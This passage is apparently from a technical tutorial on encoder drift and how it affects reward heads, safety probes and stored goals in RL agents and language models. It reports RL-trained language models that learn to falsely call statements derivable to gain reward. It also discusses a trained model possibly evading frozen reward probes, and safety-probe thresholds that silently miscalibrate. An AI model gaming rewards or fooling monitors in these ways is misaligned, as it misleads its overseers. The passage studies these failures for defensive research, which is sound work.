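where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the pattern of similarities is the same apart from its scale. CKA ignores rotations, reflections, constant shifts and changes of overall scale. It also gives most weight to the directions in which the features vary most, so it can miss a change in a low-variance direction on which the head relies.

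The Procrustes residual is whatever remains after rotating or reflecting the new features to match the old ones as closely as possible:

min over R of ‖YR − X‖² / ‖X‖²

where R ranges over all rotations and reflections. By design, it ignores any rotation, however damaging to the old head. It does count stretching, which a refit linear head could undo. (The best R can also serve as a map for translating new features back into old coordinates.)

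The next table shows all four measures applied to the upright cup, the spilled cup and the bare table. Their original features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and their original rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The angle is between the old and new lines joining the two cups' features.

| Change to the features | Mean displacement | Angle | Linear CKA | Procrustes residual | New rewards: upright, spilled, table |
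|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° anticlockwise | 0.35 | 30° | 1 | 0 | 2.23, −0.13, 0 |
| 30° clockwise | 0.35 | 30° | 1 | 0 | 1.23, 1.87, 0 |
| Axes swapped | 0.94 | 180° | 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| (1, 1) added to all | 1.41 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 5, 4, 3 |
| All features halved | 0.33 | 0° | 1 | 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Spilled cup moved to (−0.5, 2) | 0.37 | 8° | 0.92 | 0.63 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Both cups moved to (0.5, 0.5) | 0.47 | Undefined | 0.32 | 0.75 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |

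Swapping the axes reverses the preference between the cups, even though CKA and the Procrustes residual both indicate a perfect match. Moving the spilled cup to (−0.5, 2) worsens both measures but leaves every reward unchanged, because the cup moves at right angles to w. Adding (1, 1), the largest displacement in the table, also preserves the preference order.

CKA was similarly misleading in a real model update. When Shire and Kim compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer they measured, but a safety probe with a fixed threshold raised about three times as many false alarms on the newer model.

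### Why a turn of 35° did little harm

Tsatsos measured the angle and also ran the old-head test. The study trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and the other had learned to reason from examples written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Across the eight successors, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°. The probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, and these changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. The sample is small, and the error margins allow an AUC loss of up to about 0.045.

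The main reason is that, as with the cups, a linear head responds only to movement along its own weights, and features with thousands of dimensions can turn a long way without moving much in that one direction. Even the part of the turn that does affect the head can cost little. Suppose the scores of the two classes form bell curves of equal width, with their centres d widths apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

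where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe originally pointed straight from one class to the other and the class direction turns by θ, the separation shrinks to d cos θ. For the reasoning model built on Llama-3.1-8B, θ was 35° and a fresh probe had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to d = 2.09. The turn should reduce d to 1.71 and the AUC to 0.886. The old probe actually scored 0.897, compared with 0.908 on the base model. The successor separated the two classes more clearly than its base did, and this made up for much of the loss.

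In all four reasoning models, the old probes kept more of the separation than this formula predicts (88% to 98%, instead of 82% to 86%), so some of the turn may lie in directions that the probes ignore. The instruction-tuned models did not show this pattern. Tsatsos also found that directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts under the same training. A large angle therefore seems to reflect how much a model has changed overall, rather than specific damage to the safety distinction.

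The cup head's weights started at 72° to the line between the two cups, so a clockwise turn of only 18° brought them to a right angle, where the head could no longer separate the cups. A probe trained on one distinction will usually point more nearly along it, so it can turn further before it fails. A reward head that combines several considerations may, like the cup head, be nearly perpendicular to a distinction that matters, so Tsatsos's result is less reassuring for such heads.

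An old-head test can be too easy if harmful and harmless prompts use different words, because a probe that detects only those words will pass even if the encoder no longer represents harm. Tsatsos checked for this by training a classifier on short sequences of characters from the prompts. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, and the probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench it reached 0.64, and the probes beat it by 0.03 to 0.20, so for some models they did little better than the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary requests. The many false alarms described earlier came from harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

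### Ranking can survive when a threshold does not

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect changes of scale or offset that invalidate a threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports an example in language models trained by reinforcement learning to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The answer "derivable" received some reward even without a valid proof. In some runs, a correct "underivable" was rewarded only if a checker accepted the model's evidence, and in others it was rewarded at random. In ten runs on the easier version of the task, the model came to call nearly every underivable statement derivable.

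Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the original model to detect whether a statement was derivable, with 99% accuracy. When they applied it unchanged to the ten collapsed models, it still ranked the statements well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but its accuracy at the original cutoff of zero fell to between 51% and 73%. New probes reached 97.5% to 98.8% accuracy, so the features still distinguished derivable from underivable statements. The scores of underivable statements had shifted upward, averaging between +2 and +13 in the collapsed runs, compared with −9 to −18 in runs where the model stayed honest. Derivable statements in the collapsed runs averaged +22 to +27, so a higher cutoff would have separated most cases. At zero, the probe classified many underivable statements as derivable, matching the model's false answers, and a reward based on that cutoff would have reinforced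 those answers.

An ordinary model release can also change the false-alarm rate that a threshold gives. Shire and Kim set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts flagged 1% of benign prompts, then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to newer versions of the models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% on the base version of Mistral-7B to 15.12% on its instruction-tuned version. The AUROC fell by just 0.0058 in that case, and none of the 18 met Duan's criteria for a stale probe. In the case where false alarms fell by more than half, the probe had become too lenient and caught 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, while its AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

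A rare-event threshold is so fragile because it lies far out in the tail of the benign scores. If those scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-alarm rate at threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

A threshold that flags 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The rate rises to 9% if the mean rises by one standard deviation, and to 3% if the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by a quarter. In Shire and Kim's data, changes in the mean and standard deviation accounted for most of the changes in the false-alarm rate.

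The best and simplest check is to run saved benign inputs through both versions and count how many cross the threshold. In 156 comparisons at different layers, this check detected 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and did not flag 89% of the others. A rule based on AUROC detected 2% of these changes. The check needs many inputs, because a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on 1,000 inputs depends on roughly the ten highest scores. To average out the resulting noise, Shire and Kim split the inputs 1,000 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

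The overall level of a predicted reward can go wrong in the same way. Liu and colleagues added random noise to a language model's weights, which cut its average success rate from 50% to 29%. The rate predicted by their unchanged probe fell only from 52% to 46%, although the probe's AUROC was still 0.76. A system that used this prediction to decide whether to attempt a task would have greatly overestimated the chance of success. Because this kind of probe predicts the model's own success, the correct answers change whenever the model does, and the reference set needs new labels each time.

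### Finding out which features changed

When the tests reveal a problem, a sparse autoencoder can help locate it. The autoencoder breaks a feature vector into a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions, many of which people can interpret. Separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare because their entries are in arbitrary order. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one dictionary on features pooled from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its later versions, then uses it for all 13 checkpoints of a mathematics training run.

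The dictionary had 12,288 entries, with 32 active at a time. The overlap between the active entries and those of the original model (shared entries divided by all entries active in either) fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716 over 600 training steps. Most of the change was in the late layers. The largest shift in any entry's average activity was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, and 0.060 at layer 27. The entries that grew stronger mostly marked formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. The inputs to a reward head would therefore drift more on a late layer than on an early one, and the head could start to reward neat formatting if its weights overlap with those entries.

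For a linear head, each entry's contribution to the change in reward is the change in its activity times the dot product of w and the entry's direction. These contributions may not add up to the full change in reward. Du and colleagues' dictionary left about 52% of the variance in the features unexplained, and a change in that part would not appear in any entry.

Drift during reinforcement learning is sometimes small, but not always. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning had almost the same features as their base models, and that old probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. But the old cutoff failed on Bottman and Oblomkov's models, which had also changed through reinforcement learning, so the tests are still necessary when the type of training is known.

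### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old head still rank outcomes correctly? | Old-head test | Inputs with labels or rankings |
| Could a new head of the same kind do so? | Refit-head test | Enough labelled inputs to train and test it |
| Does a threshold still have the same effect? | Share of saved inputs above it, before and after | Inputs of a known class |
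| Are the margins between outcomes the same? | Differences between rewards, before and after | Saved inputs |
| Is the movement too small to matter to a linear head? | Largest displacement, multiplied by ‖w‖ | Saved inputs that cover the cases of interest |
| Has one distinction changed direction? | Angle between class directions | Inputs from two classes |
| Do inputs keep the same pattern of similarities? | Linear CKA | Unlabelled inputs |
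| Is the change only a rotation, reflection or shift? | Procrustes residual | Unlabelled inputs |
| Which features changed? | One dictionary for all versions | Many inputs, encoded by every version |

The old-head test and the threshold count are the first tests to run because they measure the reward that the system will use. They also take little compute, since they only require passing the saved inputs through the new encoder. The refit-head test becomes necessary when either of them shows a problem. It is also worth running occasionally when neither does, because it is the only test in the table that detects information the old head leaves unused. CKA, the angle and the Procrustes residual are most useful for diagnosing a failure that the reward tests have already found. None of these three measures can justify accepting a new encoder, and that decision also depends on how much harm a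 wrong reward would do.

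## Freezing the encoder

The surest way to keep an old head valid is never to change the encoder that supplies its features. Some engineers freeze one encoder for the whole agent, so that the policy, planner and reward head all use the same fixed features. Others keep training the agent's encoder but also keep a frozen copy of an earlier version, which processes the same inputs and supplies features only to the objective. A single frozen encoder takes less compute, but it limits the agent to the information its features contain. Keeping a separate copy avoids that limit, but may mean storing and running a second network.

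### What freezing guarantees

With a fixed encoder φ₀ and a fixed head h, the reward

r(x) = h(φ₀(x))

is a fixed function of the raw input. The same input always earns the same reward, and a stored goal embedding always matches the picture it came from. In Chu's bound, the drift d is zero, so the reward cannot change however sensitive the head is.

Freezing the encoder keeps a reward head valid only if everything between the input and the reward stays fixed, and fixing the weights may not achieve that. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a running average from each feature and divides the result by a running standard deviation. Both update as new images pass through. Suppose a feature has the value 6 for a picture of the upright cup, the running average is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the layer outputs (6 − 4)/2 = 1. If a week of dim pictures then lowers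 the average to 2, the same picture gives an output of 2, although no weight has changed. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deliberately freezes the weights of a pretrained image network but lets the statistics update, which helped its agents adapt to changes in what they saw. A fixed reward head on the same network would give the same picture different rewards as the statistics changed. In PyTorch, turning off gradients does not stop these updates, so the engineer also has to switch the layer to evaluation mode.

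Freezing makes a reward consistent, but not necessarily correct. If φ₀ gives a cup of water and a cup of bleach the same features, further experience will not separate them. If φ₀ has never processed anything like a glass teapot, it may produce meaningless features for one, and the head will give the teapot the same meaningless reward every time. Because the reward is fixed, the policy also has plenty of time to find errors in it, such as rewarding a photograph of a cup propped on the table.

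### Compact, sufficient and stable features

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, described this trade-off for agents that learn from curiosity alone. Their agents received no reward from the game. Each earned the error of a network f that tried to predict the features of the next observation:

r = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here x_t is the current observation and a_t the action. The reward for a familiar place falls as f improves, which is the purpose of the method, because it sends the agent somewhere new. But the reward also changes if φ is still learning, and Burda and colleagues wanted to minimise that. They asked for features that are compact (few dimensions and little irrelevant detail), sufficient (all the important information) and stable. They rated four candidates:

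| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| A random network that never trains | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics: a network that learns to tell which action the agent took between two frames | Yes | Maybe | No |
| A variational autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No |

Random features did surprisingly well. Across 48 Atari games, agents using them collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 70% of the games, compared with 75% for agents using inverse-dynamics features. In a direct comparison, the learned features did better in 55% of the games, which is about 26 of the 48. Pixels worked badly everywhere, and the autoencoder was somewhat unstable. Burda and colleagues suggest that the fixed target made prediction easier, and that Atari images are simple enough for a random network to preserve what matters. (Their feature network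 used batch normalisation, so even the random features may not have been perfectly fixed.)

The learned features had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar images. Agents practised on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and then continued on another. Practice helped with both kinds of features on level 1-2, which has the same daytime colours, but only with the learned ones on level 1-3, which is set at night. The comparison covers only one pair of levels, and Burda and colleagues call for more tests.

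One compromise is to train an encoder first and then freeze it. The training images must cover the whole game, but an agent that acts at random only collects images from near its starting point. Networks pretrained on huge collections of images avoid this problem if those images have enough in common with what the agent will see.

### A frozen copy for a language model's reward

In language models, a frozen copy often takes no extra memory. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalises a model for moving too far from its starting version, so the system already keeps that version loaded. Chu uses the starting version's features in MeRLa, a small network that adjusts an ordinary reward model's score. MeRLa takes as input a vector for the prompt, a vector for the response and the difference between them. Chu multiplies its output by 0.3 and adds the result to the score. Chu trains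 MeRLa on 64 auxiliary tasks and freezes it before the reinforcement learning begins.

For comparison, Chu also ran MeRLa with an evolving encoder, using features from the model being trained. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of MeRLa's output was 0.002 with the frozen encoder and 0.087 with the evolving one. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges responses to instructions, was 90.8% with the frozen encoder and 87.1% with the evolving one. The same training method without MeRLa reached 84.3%, so MeRLa added 6.5 percentage points with the frozen encoder and 2.8 with the evolving one.

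This is one ablation on one model, LLaMA-3-8B, and the variances are hard to interpret. A fixed head on a fixed encoder always gives the same response the same score, so the variance of 0.002 must come from something else, perhaps changes in the responses. The same source may also account for part of the 0.087 variance.

Prasad and colleagues ran their probes on a frozen copy of the original model, mainly because the student (the model in training) might otherwise have learned to change how it represents a false correction instead of writing a true one. With the frozen copy, the student can raise its reward only by writing different text.

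After 360 training steps, Prasad and colleagues tested whether they still needed the frozen copy of the original model. They used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 candidate corrections, once with the frozen copy's features and once with the student's. The chosen corrections fixed or retracted essentially the same share of false claims in both cases, so a deployed system can run without a second 12-billion-parameter model. But the test used a single random seed, and the reward during training was computed from the frozen copy's features, so it gave the student no direct incentive to change its own. The probes might have stopped working if the reward had been computed from the student's features.

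A frozen copy can't stop the student from finding text that fools the probes, so Prasad and colleagues also looked for signs of that. The student could have evaded the probes by making fewer claims, but it made 63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model. In 1,000 comparisons, a separate language model preferred the student's answer 50.9% of the time, so overall quality did not seem to suffer. They accept that evasion could still become a problem with more training.

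Computing rewards with the frozen copy was also cheap, costing about $3,800 for the first 300 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having a large model check the same text with web searches would have cost about $344,000.

### Planning towards a goal image

When the whole agent works on frozen features, a stored goal and the agent's predictions stay in the same coordinates. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds a planner this way on DINOv2, an image network trained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and produces a feature vector for each. *DINO-WM* keeps this network frozen and trains a second one, on recorded movements without rewards, to predict how the patch features will change after an action.

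A user specifies a task with a picture of the desired outcome, and the planner scores each candidate sequence of actions by

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

where ẑ_T stands for the predicted features at the end and z_g for those of the goal picture. It keeps the sequences with the lowest cost, proposes new ones similar to them and repeats the process. After acting, it plans again from the new view.

Freezing also protects the predictor's training, because the encoder cannot make prediction trivial by giving every image the same features.

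Zhou and colleagues tried several frozen encoders, which makes it possible to separate stability from sufficiency. All of them were equally stable, but their success rates over 50 trials per task were very different:

| Frozen encoder | Output | Maze | Room with a wall | Robot arm reaching | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | A vector per patch | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
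| DINO summary | One vector | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| R3M, made for robotics | One vector | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, an older image classifier | One vector | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |

All of these encoders were good enough for the simple maze. Zhou and colleagues think that, for the other tasks, compressing an image into a single vector discarded the spatial detail the planner needed.

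Even with patch features, DINO-WM struggled with some unfamiliar inputs. It succeeded 82% of the time when the wall and door were in new places, but only 34% of the time with new block shapes. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) retested it on the block-pushing task in *stable-worldmodel* and confirmed that it does well under familiar conditions, with 92% success. In a harder version of the test, it succeeded 20% of the time, and changing one visual property reduced this to between 4% and 18%. Two planners that had learned their own encoders succeeded 51% of the time in the harder version, but a new background colour reduced this to 6%, compared with 10% for DINO-WM. Encoder drift cannot explain DINO-WM's failures, because its encoder never changed. Some of them may come from the predictor rather than the encoder, since the predictor also had to work with unfamiliar features.

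### When distance in frozen features misleads

Frozen features can contain enough information and still make a poor objective. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) proves that a planner can get stuck even if its predictions are perfect. In its example, the agent's features move along the curve (s, s²), the goal is at s = 2, and each action increases s by at most 1/8. The squared distance to the goal is

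D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²

At s = −1, the distance D is 18. A planner that looks five actions ahead can reach at most s = −0.375, where D is 20.5. Every forward move within its reach raises D above 18, so it stands still forever. It would have to look 11 actions ahead to find a lower D. The paper's remedy is to aim for nearer targets along a recorded route.

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* leaves the encoder and predictor frozen and instead changes how the distance between predicted and goal features is measured. In one of its tasks, a ball has to pass through a doorway to reach the next room, but a position just across the wall from the goal can look almost right. The method passes both sets of features through a small correction network before comparing them. This network initially leaves the features unchanged, then learns from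 successful attempts that later views should usually be closer to the goal than earlier ones. The first attempts start near the goal, where the original distance works well, and later ones start gradually further away.

The correction raised success from 54% to 98% in the two rooms and from 82% to 96% in a maze. Where the wall blocked the straight path, successes rose from 4 to 22 out of 23. The frozen features therefore already held the necessary information, and only the distance measure had to change. The same picture can earn different rewards while the correction network is training, so the guarantee applies only once that network is frozen too.

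*Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) also keeps the features frozen, but measures distance only within a subspace that matters for planning. This worked better than using the full feature space, because much of what the features contain is irrelevant to the plan.

### Frozen against trained encoders

The largest loss from freezing appears in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small policy to imitate demonstrations of the 40 simulated robot-arm tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. The policy's image encoder started as a small pretrained DINOv2 network. The success rate was 97.0% when the encoder trained along with the rest of the policy and 77.2% when it stayed frozen. An encoder that started from random weights and trained fully reached 78.1%, about the same as the frozen one, so pretraining helped a great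 deal, but only when combined with fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues then trained a probe to predict the demonstrated actions from the policy's visual features. The probe explained 81% of the variance with the fine-tuned encoder and 24% with the frozen one. This does not prove that DINOv2 itself lost the missing detail, because the policy compresses each camera view from 256 patch vectors to 48 before the probe reads them, and some of the detail may have been lost in that step. The comparison used one random seed, and the test scenes resembled the training scenes.

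Freezing the encoder helped in a navigation task. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find an object in a simulated house, then changed the house's appearance without changing its layout. One agent, TD-MPC2, is a planner that normally learns its encoder while learning to predict rewards and future features. In the original house, it succeeded 99% of the time with either its own encoder or frozen DINOv2 features. After the surfaces, lighting and objects had all changed, it succeeded 83% of the time with the frozen features and 51% with its own encoder.

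The two versions of TD-MPC2 differed in more than whether the encoder was frozen. The version with its own encoder saw three small frames at a time, while the other received features of a single, larger frame from a very large pretrained network. The choice of pretrained network also mattered. PPO agents succeeded in the fully changed house 66% of the time with frozen DINOv2 features, 37% and 25% with two other frozen encoders, and 29% with an encoder trained from scratch.

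TD-MPC2 on DINOv2 features also does not guarantee a fixed reward. A small trainable network sits between the frozen features and the reward predictor, so the predictor's inputs can still drift. Its better results are evidence that pretrained features work well in new surroundings, but they are not evidence that preventing drift caused the improvement.

*WoMAP* (2025) found that fine-tuning the encoder could disrupt training. Its robot searches for an object by predicting how each camera movement will change the encoder's features and how clearly the object will then be visible. The reward labels come from a separate object detector. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the training loss fell steadily. With a fine-tuned encoder, training often failed to reduce the loss or produced numerical errors, and the resulting planners found fewer objects. An encoder trained from scratch also did worse than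 the frozen one.

| Study | What the network learns to predict | Frozen encoder | Trained encoder | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Demonstrated actions | 77.2% success | 97.0% success | Familiar scenes |
| Srivastava and colleagues, TD-MPC2 | Rewards, values and its own future features | 99% success | 99% success | The training house |
| Srivastava and colleagues, TD-MPC2 | The same | 83% success | 51% success | The same house with a new appearance |
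| *WoMAP* | Detector scores and its own future features | More successful | Less successful, with unstable training | New scenes |

Chen and colleagues and *WoMAP* started from the same size of DINOv2 network, with about 22 million weights, and reached opposite conclusions. One likely reason is that their training targets differ. Chen and colleagues used demonstrated actions, which stay the same as fine-tuning changes the encoder. In *WoMAP*, part of the target is the encoder's own output for the next image, which changes whenever the encoder does. *WoMAP* also used a learning rate of 0.0005, which is high for a pretrained network, and a lower one might have avoided the instability.

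The tasks also require different features. Grasping an object requires its exact position, which fine-tuning can help the encoder capture. Finding a fridge in a repainted house requires features that ignore the paint, and training with only one set of walls does little to encourage them. Srivastava and colleagues found, for example, that replacing only the goal object with another of the same type cut the success rate of PPO with its own encoder from 94% to 58%, while the agents with frozen encoders stayed at 82% or above.

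Earlier results for planners are mixed too. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that pretrained features neither reduced the amount of experience needed nor helped in unfamiliar settings. According to *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the 2024 analysis concluded that frozen features limited how well the planner could model rewards. Srivastava and colleagues write that the 2025 study did find benefits when the visual change was severe. They list three untested differences that could explain why their own result differs from the 2024 one: the 2024 study varied the visual factors during training, used simulated scenes unlike their indoor ones, and passed the frozen features through a single linear layer.

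Some systems freeze only part of the encoder. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) freezes the first three layers to preserve general visual knowledge and trains the last layer together with the planner's world model. This may recover some task-specific detail, but the final features can drift again, so a fixed head or stored goal that depends on them is no longer guaranteed to stay valid. A fixed head that uses the third layer's output would avoid this problem because those features don't change.

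A separate frozen copy of the encoder works better when the policy needs fine-tuning but the objective must stay fixed. The loss that Chen and colleagues measured was in the robot's ability to act, and their policy could in principle fine-tune its encoder while a frozen copy of DINOv2 was used to judge the outcome. None of these robot studies tested that arrangement, but judging whether a cup is upright may take less visual detail than picking it up. A separate copy is harder to use in a planner like DINO-WM, which has to predict features in the same space where it compares them with the goal. If the planner's own encoder changed, the planner would need a second predictor for the frozen features.

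## Training the encoder and the reward head together

A planner can keep training its encoder without a frozen copy if its reward head trains at the same time. TD-MPC2, the planner from the repainted-house experiment, normally works this way. It has an encoder, a predictor that estimates the next features after an action, a reward head, a value head that estimates total future reward, and a policy that suggests actions to the planner. All but the policy train on one combined loss.

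### The joint loss of TD-MPC2

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train the agent on short sequences from a replay buffer of raw observations, actions and rewards. The encoder turns the first observation in a sequence into features, and the predictor works forward from there through the recorded actions. Every step t adds three terms to the loss:

‖ẑ_{t+1} − sg(φ(x_{t+1}))‖² + CE(r̂_t, r_t) + CE(q̂_t, q_t)

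The hats mark predictions, and later steps count for less.

The first term compares the predicted features with the features of the next observation. The stop-gradient, sg, treats φ(x_{t+1}) as a constant during training, so the gradient only pulls the prediction towards the target. This makes the features less likely to collapse to a single point, but doesn't rule it out, because giving every observation the same features would still reduce this term to zero.

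In the second term, r_t is the reward the environment gave, and CE is cross-entropy, a loss for predicting categories. TD-MPC2 sorts rewards into bins on a logarithmic scale so that the same settings work for tasks with large and small rewards, and it uses cross-entropy because the bins are categories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simplifies the term to a squared error, (r̂_t − r_t)², the same kind of fitting loss as in the cup example.

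The target for the value head, q_t, is the real reward plus a discounted estimate of the rewards that follow. A slowly averaged copy of the value head supplies that estimate, so the real reward is the only part of the target that comes from outside the agent.

The policy trains to choose actions with high estimated value. The gradient of this objective could inflate the rewards if it reached the encoder, but Hansen and colleagues use it to update only the policy's own weights. They also divide the features into groups and apply a softmax to each, which makes the numbers in a group positive with a sum of 1. The features therefore can't all shrink or grow together, although they can still swap places.

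Dreamer, another family of agents, also trains its features to reconstruct the observation, so the encoder gets a training signal that doesn't depend on rewards. Nhu, Son and Lin (2025) explain in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* that TD-MPC2 omits reconstruction because it takes a lot of computation and much of an observation is irrelevant to control.

### Why the labels hold the objective in place

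Nothing in TD-MPC2's loss keeps the features in the same coordinates. The reward head adapts as the features change because the environment still gives the same reward for the same outcome, and every training step moves the head's prediction towards that reward.

Suppose the two axes in the cup example swap, so that the upright cup moves to (0, 1) and the spilled cup to (1, 0). The old head, (2, 1), now predicts a reward of 1 for the upright cup and 2 for the spilled cup, but the actual rewards are still 2 and 1. If the encoder stays fixed, one fitting step on each cup, with a step size of 0.5, changes the head to (1.5, 1.5). Another step on each changes it to (1.25, 1.75), which again predicts a higher reward for the upright cup. Further steps bring the head towards (1, 2), which predicts both rewards exactly.

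In a jointly trained system, the labels hold the objective fixed while the features and the head both change, because the labels are attached to raw observations. A reward of 2 for an image of an upright cup remains correct however the encoder represents the image. Any errors in the labels also become part of the objective. If the environment rewards a photograph of an upright cup as though it were a real one, joint training will preserve that mistake through every change of encoder.

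Real drift is usually more gradual than a swap, and the head always lags slightly behind it. Suppose drift pushes one predicted reward in the wrong direction by δ at every step, and the head corrects a fraction κ of its error whenever it sees a label. If labels arrive every n steps, the error just before each correction settles at

nδ / κ

With δ = 0.01, κ = 0.1 and a label at every step, the error is 0.1, which is small compared with the one-point difference between the cups. With a label every ten steps, the error is one point, enough to cancel that difference. If the labels stop while the encoder keeps changing, the error grows by one point every 100 steps.

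A replay buffer can delay this problem. If no new rewards arrive, the agent can keep training on old labelled observations, encoding them again each time. The problem arises when the encoder trains on new, unlabelled experience and the labelled examples are no longer included. This can easily happen by accident because the feature-prediction term doesn't need rewards. An engineer who expects labels to run out can keep replaying the old ones, freeze the encoder when they do, or refit the head periodically.

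Joint training does not correct stored goal embeddings or separately trained probes, and it may make them stale sooner because it keeps changing the encoder.

### When the labels cover only old situations

Replaying old labels can't correct the reward in situations that those labels don't cover. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed how training a good encoder with a new head can make this problem worse. Their argument uses a linear encoder followed by a linear head v, as in the earlier example of fine-tuning on another task. One gradient step of size η, on a training input x with prediction error e, changes the features of any other input x′ by

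−η e (x · x′) v

A randomly initialized head usually makes large errors, so e is large and the early steps move the features a long way in a direction set by that head. Inputs that don't overlap with any training input keep their old features. The head adapts to the features that moved, so its predictions are wrong for inputs whose features didn't. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

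Suppose a robot's encoder represents an upright cup in the kitchen and an upright cup in the workshop by a single feature, equal to 1 for both. Both cups should earn a reward of 1, but only the kitchen cup has a label. A new reward head multiplies the feature by a weight that starts at 2, so it predicts a reward of 2 for each cup. If the encoder and head then train together with the same small learning rate, the kitchen feature falls to 0.55 and the head's weight to 1.82. Their product is 1, which is the correct reward for the kitchen cup. But the workshop feature is still 1, because the two pictures don't overlap, so the workshop cup gets a reward of 1.82.

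If the head trains first, with the encoder frozen, it moves from 2 to 1 and the error on the kitchen cup disappears. When the encoder is then unfrozen, no error remains to change it, and both cups have the correct reward.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using ten datasets in which the test images differed from the training images. Training the whole network gave higher average accuracy than training the head alone on familiar images (85% against 83%), but lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones (59% against 66%). Fitting the head first and then training the whole network was better than both. It beat training the whole network from the start by 1 percentage point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

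The advantage of freezing the encoder depends on good pretrained features and a large difference between the training and test images. If the encoder is weaker, or the test images are very close to the training ones, ordinary fine-tuning could do better than training only the head. Stopping fine-tuning early does not replace fitting the head first, because in the paper's linear model, fine-tuning never passes through a point that does well on unfamiliar inputs.

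Fitting the head first also makes sense when adding a reward head to a working agent, although these experiments did not test that case. It should also do less damage to other heads on the same encoder, because the features change less. But it mainly removes the large errors at the start of training. If fitting the labels later requires different features, the encoder will still change, and errors in situations the labels don't cover will still go uncorrected.

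### When the reward is also learned

TD-MPC2 receives a reward from its environment at every step, but many robots have no such signal. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, trained robots from demonstrations alone, without rewards or a record of the demonstrator's actions. Their system, MPAIL2, has the same main parts as TD-MPC2, but it infers the reward while it learns the task. Its reward network takes the features of two consecutive observations and trains to maximise

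average reward of demonstrations − average reward of the robot's experience − penalty

where the penalty keeps the reward from changing too steeply between the two. As the robot improves, its experience changes, so this reward would keep moving even if the encoder were frozen. The demonstrations are the part that stays fixed. MPAIL2 stores them as raw observations and encodes them again for every update, so they never go stale.

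MPAIL2 trains its encoder only to predict future features and does not update it with reward or value gradients. With 10 demonstrations and under 40 minutes of training, a real robot arm learned to pick up and place a block, with a success rate of 82% at its best checkpoint and 68% at its last.

To test the separation, Han and colleagues also let the reward and value gradients update the encoder in a simulated block-pushing task. In four of five runs, the features of the demonstrations collapsed nearly to a single point for part of the training. This never happened with standard MPAIL2. During a collapse, the reward network could not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, so the robot had nothing to learn from. The three runs that stayed collapsed longest almost never succeeded, and the average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

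A likely reason is that the inferred reward has no external target values. In TD-MPC2, the encoder and head must together produce a reward of 2 for the upright cup if that is what the environment gave. In MPAIL2, the loss depends only on the difference between two averages, and the reward network that defines this difference changes during training. The experiment added the reward and value gradients at the same time, so it doesn't show which one caused the damage. It also rescaled them at every update to match the size of the feature-prediction gradient, which TD-MPC2 does not do, so a smaller share might have been harmless.

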